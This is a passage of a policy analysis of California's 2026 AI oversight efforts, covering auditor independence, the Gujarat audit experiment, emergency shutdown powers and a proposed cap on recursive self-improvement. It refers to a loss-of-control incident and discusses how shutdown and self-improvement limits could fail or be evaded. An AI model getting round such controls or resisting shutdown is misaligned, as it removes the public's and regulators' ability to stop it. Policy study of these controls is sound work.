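At a hearing on AB 1405, summarised by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to financial audits, without which he said business would not work. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, so a register of auditors would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". Financial auditors check a company against long-established accounting rules, whereas an AI auditor may have only the company's own framework to check against, however vague it is.

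### Auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an outside audit every year, and let each factory choose and pay its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest had randomly assigned auditors, who received a flat fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

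Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The true figure was 59%, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

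California's arrangement is largely the same as Gujarat's old audit system. The company chooses its auditor and may pay the market rate, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. But the auditor still wants the company to hire it again next year. SB 813 gives the agency grounds for suspending a bad auditor, but it does not set up a second team to identify bad auditors.

The state could copy the experiment more closely by charging every large developer a fee, assigning the auditors itself, and paying others to repeat a sample of the tests. The researchers changed several things together, so copying only the cheapest would be risky. Gujarat's regulator also received the audit reports and could punish a factory based on them. If Halden's auditor honestly reports that Halden skipped its laboratory trial, but only Halden reads the report, it may have little effect.

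Pollution is also easier to measure. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent teams evaluating the same AI model may reach different answers. A second team can still repeat a test if the developer keeps the model version the first team tested, and AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for ten years.

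### Too few evaluators

According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Only a few organisations have much experience with frontier models, and they depend on developers in different ways.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who decides what it can examine | What it can make a developer do |
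|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | Mainly donors | The developer, by agreement | Nothing, though it can publish criticism |
| CAISI, the US federal testing body | Federal government | The developer, by agreement | Nothing |
| The EU's AI Office | European Union | The AI Office, within the limits of the AI Act | Hand over evidence and reduce risks, or face a fine |
| An auditor designated under SB 813 | Possibly the developer | The developer, by contract | Nothing |

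An auditor's independence depends on access as well as money. METR and Redwood Research did not need OpenAI's fees, but OpenAI still limited what they could investigate after the Hugging Face attack. An auditor paid by the developer but with a legal right to see everything might find out more.

The shortage also makes Gujarat's method harder to use. If five large developers share three competent auditors, random assignment will keep sending the same auditors back to the same companies. The state would also hesitate to suspend one of the three for poor work, since its clients would have no replacement.

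Accounting firms could add to the supply of auditors fairly quickly, and AB 1405 makes this easier by accepting their existing professional rules in place of its own independence standards. Accountants are good at checking whether a company followed a procedure but, like America's meat inspectors, are less likely to notice a bad plan, such as one with a virology test that is too easy. The Business Software Alliance points out that SB 813 doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience or independently validated methods. The agency could add both to its criteria.

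### From the executive order to the November report

The Hugging Face attack prompted Newsom to issue an executive order nine days after he signed the two laws. The order told the agency to speed up its work on both laws and to consult experts on going further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). According to Moses, the criteria that SB 813 had required by 2028 are now due by 1 May 2027.

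The experts were to consider placing a verification organisation permanently inside each frontier developer, having outsiders verify the documents that SB 53 requires, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models. They were also to consider adding loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack, to the incidents that companies must report. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

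The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its main proposals appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The first is that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Legislators had removed state standards from SB 813 less than three months earlier.

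A baseline that specifies a test or a maximum level of risk would be command-and-control regulation. To write one for biological weapons, officials would need to know which laboratory steps novices usually fail at, how much help with those steps is too much, and how quickly better software will make the test obsolete. Like the output floor in banking, the baseline would limit how much a company can rely on its own judgement. It would also guard against the kind of capture seen in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because the state would have written the disputed rule.

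The main danger is that developers could focus on passing audits rather than on improving safety. Capture could also recur while officials draft the standards. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers should be there, but the agency needs someone on its own staff who can tell when they are wrong. A standard for "all" AI companies would answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but it would have to be very light for a start-up that sorts invoices.

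### Outside verification at every stage

The report proposes compulsory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. This is meta-regulation, with private verifiers doing much of the supervising. The state would have to know whether the verifiers understood each model and whether the company had shown them everything important, but it would not have to understand every model itself.

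Permanent on-site verifiers would make it harder for a developer to ignore the law. They might hear about shared passwords or an unauthorised message board that an auditor on a yearly visit would miss. But capture would also be more likely, because verifiers would work alongside the developer's staff and may come to share their view of which risks are realistic. The state could rotate verifiers, though not very often while there are so few.

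Newsom's order had also mentioned the possibility of having independent third parties write the developers' safety plans. A company could then no longer choose convenient wording, but its staff might treat the plan as someone else's paperwork, as some Australian miners treated the manual from head office. Whoever wrote the plan also should not verify it, and AB 1405's ban on auditors assessing their own work might require a second organisation to do that.

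### Emergency shutdowns

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The November report's proposal would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It combines this direct command with meta-regulation, since each company would develop its own procedure for containing and stopping a model and have it verified.

Officials would need reliable information within hours. For five days after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, an official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to call. This proposal therefore depends on the one to expand incident reporting. The state would also need to know where copies of the model were running and what else would stop working if they were shut down. Losing a model that helps run a hospital's pharmacy could hurt people, while losing one that writes its letters would be an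 inconvenience. Even with this information, ordering the developer to shut down the model would not stop a stolen copy.

A company would find it difficult to ignore a shutdown power once the state used it, but officials may never dare to use it, as with the harshest sanction in any enforcement pyramid. Smaller powers would help, such as ordering a company to pause one experiment or cut one group of agents off from the internet. Staff might also hesitate to report an early warning if they thought it could lead to a shutdown of the company's main product. Regular drills, observed by a verifier, would at least show whether the shutdown mechanism worked before anyone needed it.

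Moses expects the legislature to pass some version of a shutdown law, although AI companies tend to oppose giving governments this power.

### A cap on AI that develops its successor

The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. A cap would be command-and-control regulation. Because it would apply to rival developers at the same time, it would weaken Anthropic's argument that competition justified dropping its promise to pause.

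There is no agreed unit for such a cap. The state could limit the computing power that AI agents use for research, the share of experiments they run without approval, or the speed at which models improve. Developers have all of this information and the state has almost none. Even Anthropic found it hard in November to judge whether it had met its own threshold for AI research. An official relying on the company's figures would struggle to do better, so the state would first need the transparency about automated research that the report calls for.

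The words "without human input" could also make the law easy to evade. Halden might let its agents design the next model and pay an engineer to approve each step, four hundred times a day. A human would be involved, but the research would barely slow. A limit on computing power would be harder to evade this way, but it would also stop some harmless work, and a developer could move the research to another state.

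Some people worried about AI would still put the cap ahead of the other proposals. A commenter on Moses's post argued that the next few models will not be unsafe in themselves and that the urgent task is to slow down training. On that view, safety requirements are a "speedbump". They might slow training more if failing a test delayed the next run, but a baseline that every developer can pass would not slow anyone down.

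### Who would do the work

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditors' register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate covered enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them. Judging evaluations, writing standards and deciding when to shut down a model would need different staff. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 20, fewer than the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit. That is little compared with a frontier developer's spending, and the state could recover the money through fees, but the state would have to offer salaries that public agencies rarely pay.

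The state also has few people outside government to check its work. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 people work full time on AI safety in California's legislature and the campaigns around it.

The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts for the November report. Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and later the White House's first chief digital officer. Alondra Nelson used to run the White House science office. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the US AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor, studies how to design legal and technical systems for AI.

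These careers, like the job changes among people who worked on the Carnegie study of SB 53, are not evidence that anyone acted improperly. A state that refused to hire or consult people with industry experience would know even less than it does now. But the same few people may carry one set of assumptions from a company to an institute and then into a regulation, which is closer to Teubner's idea of capture than to Stigler's. California could reduce this risk by publishing the reasons for each standard, so that a virologist or security expert with no connection to the group could find mistakes in them.

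### What could stop the proposals

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), safety advocates support the recommendations, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. To take effect sooner, a bill would normally need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds majority. In its last vote, SB 813 won the support of 37 of the state's 40 senators, but it imposed no requirements on developers.

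Congress could also override whatever California passes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the idea has returned in two drafts. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

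The House draft would probably suspend much of SB 53 and block most of the November proposals for three years, and replace them with duties no stricter than SB 53's. That is a long time to rely on those duties, given how much the Hugging Face attack changed what officials thought they needed to know. California could probably still use its general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, as its Attorney General did against OpenAI, but only after something had gone wrong.

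A draft under negotiation in the Senate is more ambitious. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Like the other draft, it would override state AI laws. Giving up those laws could be worthwhile if federal officials used the blocking power competently, since no state currently has a comparable power and a developer could not avoid it by moving to another state. If officials did not use it, the country would lose California's weaker law without gaining any protection in return. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states can exceed. Neither draft had become law by early December.

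President Trump has taken the opposite side. In December 2025 he ordered the Department of Justice to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, and Moses reports that California's are among its targets. According to WilmerHale, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump at the end of September 2026 and endorsed a federal preference for self-regulation over government oversight. Some of these companies had recently asked for stricter rules, so it is hard to know which position they would defend if a serious bill came to a vote.

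A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court. It will probably argue that California is interfering with commerce between the states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were outside the state. That ruling helps California, but an order to shut down a model used in all fifty states would be harder to defend than a rule about pork sold in California. The register of auditors is probably the safest of these measures in court, but it also changes developers' behavior the least.
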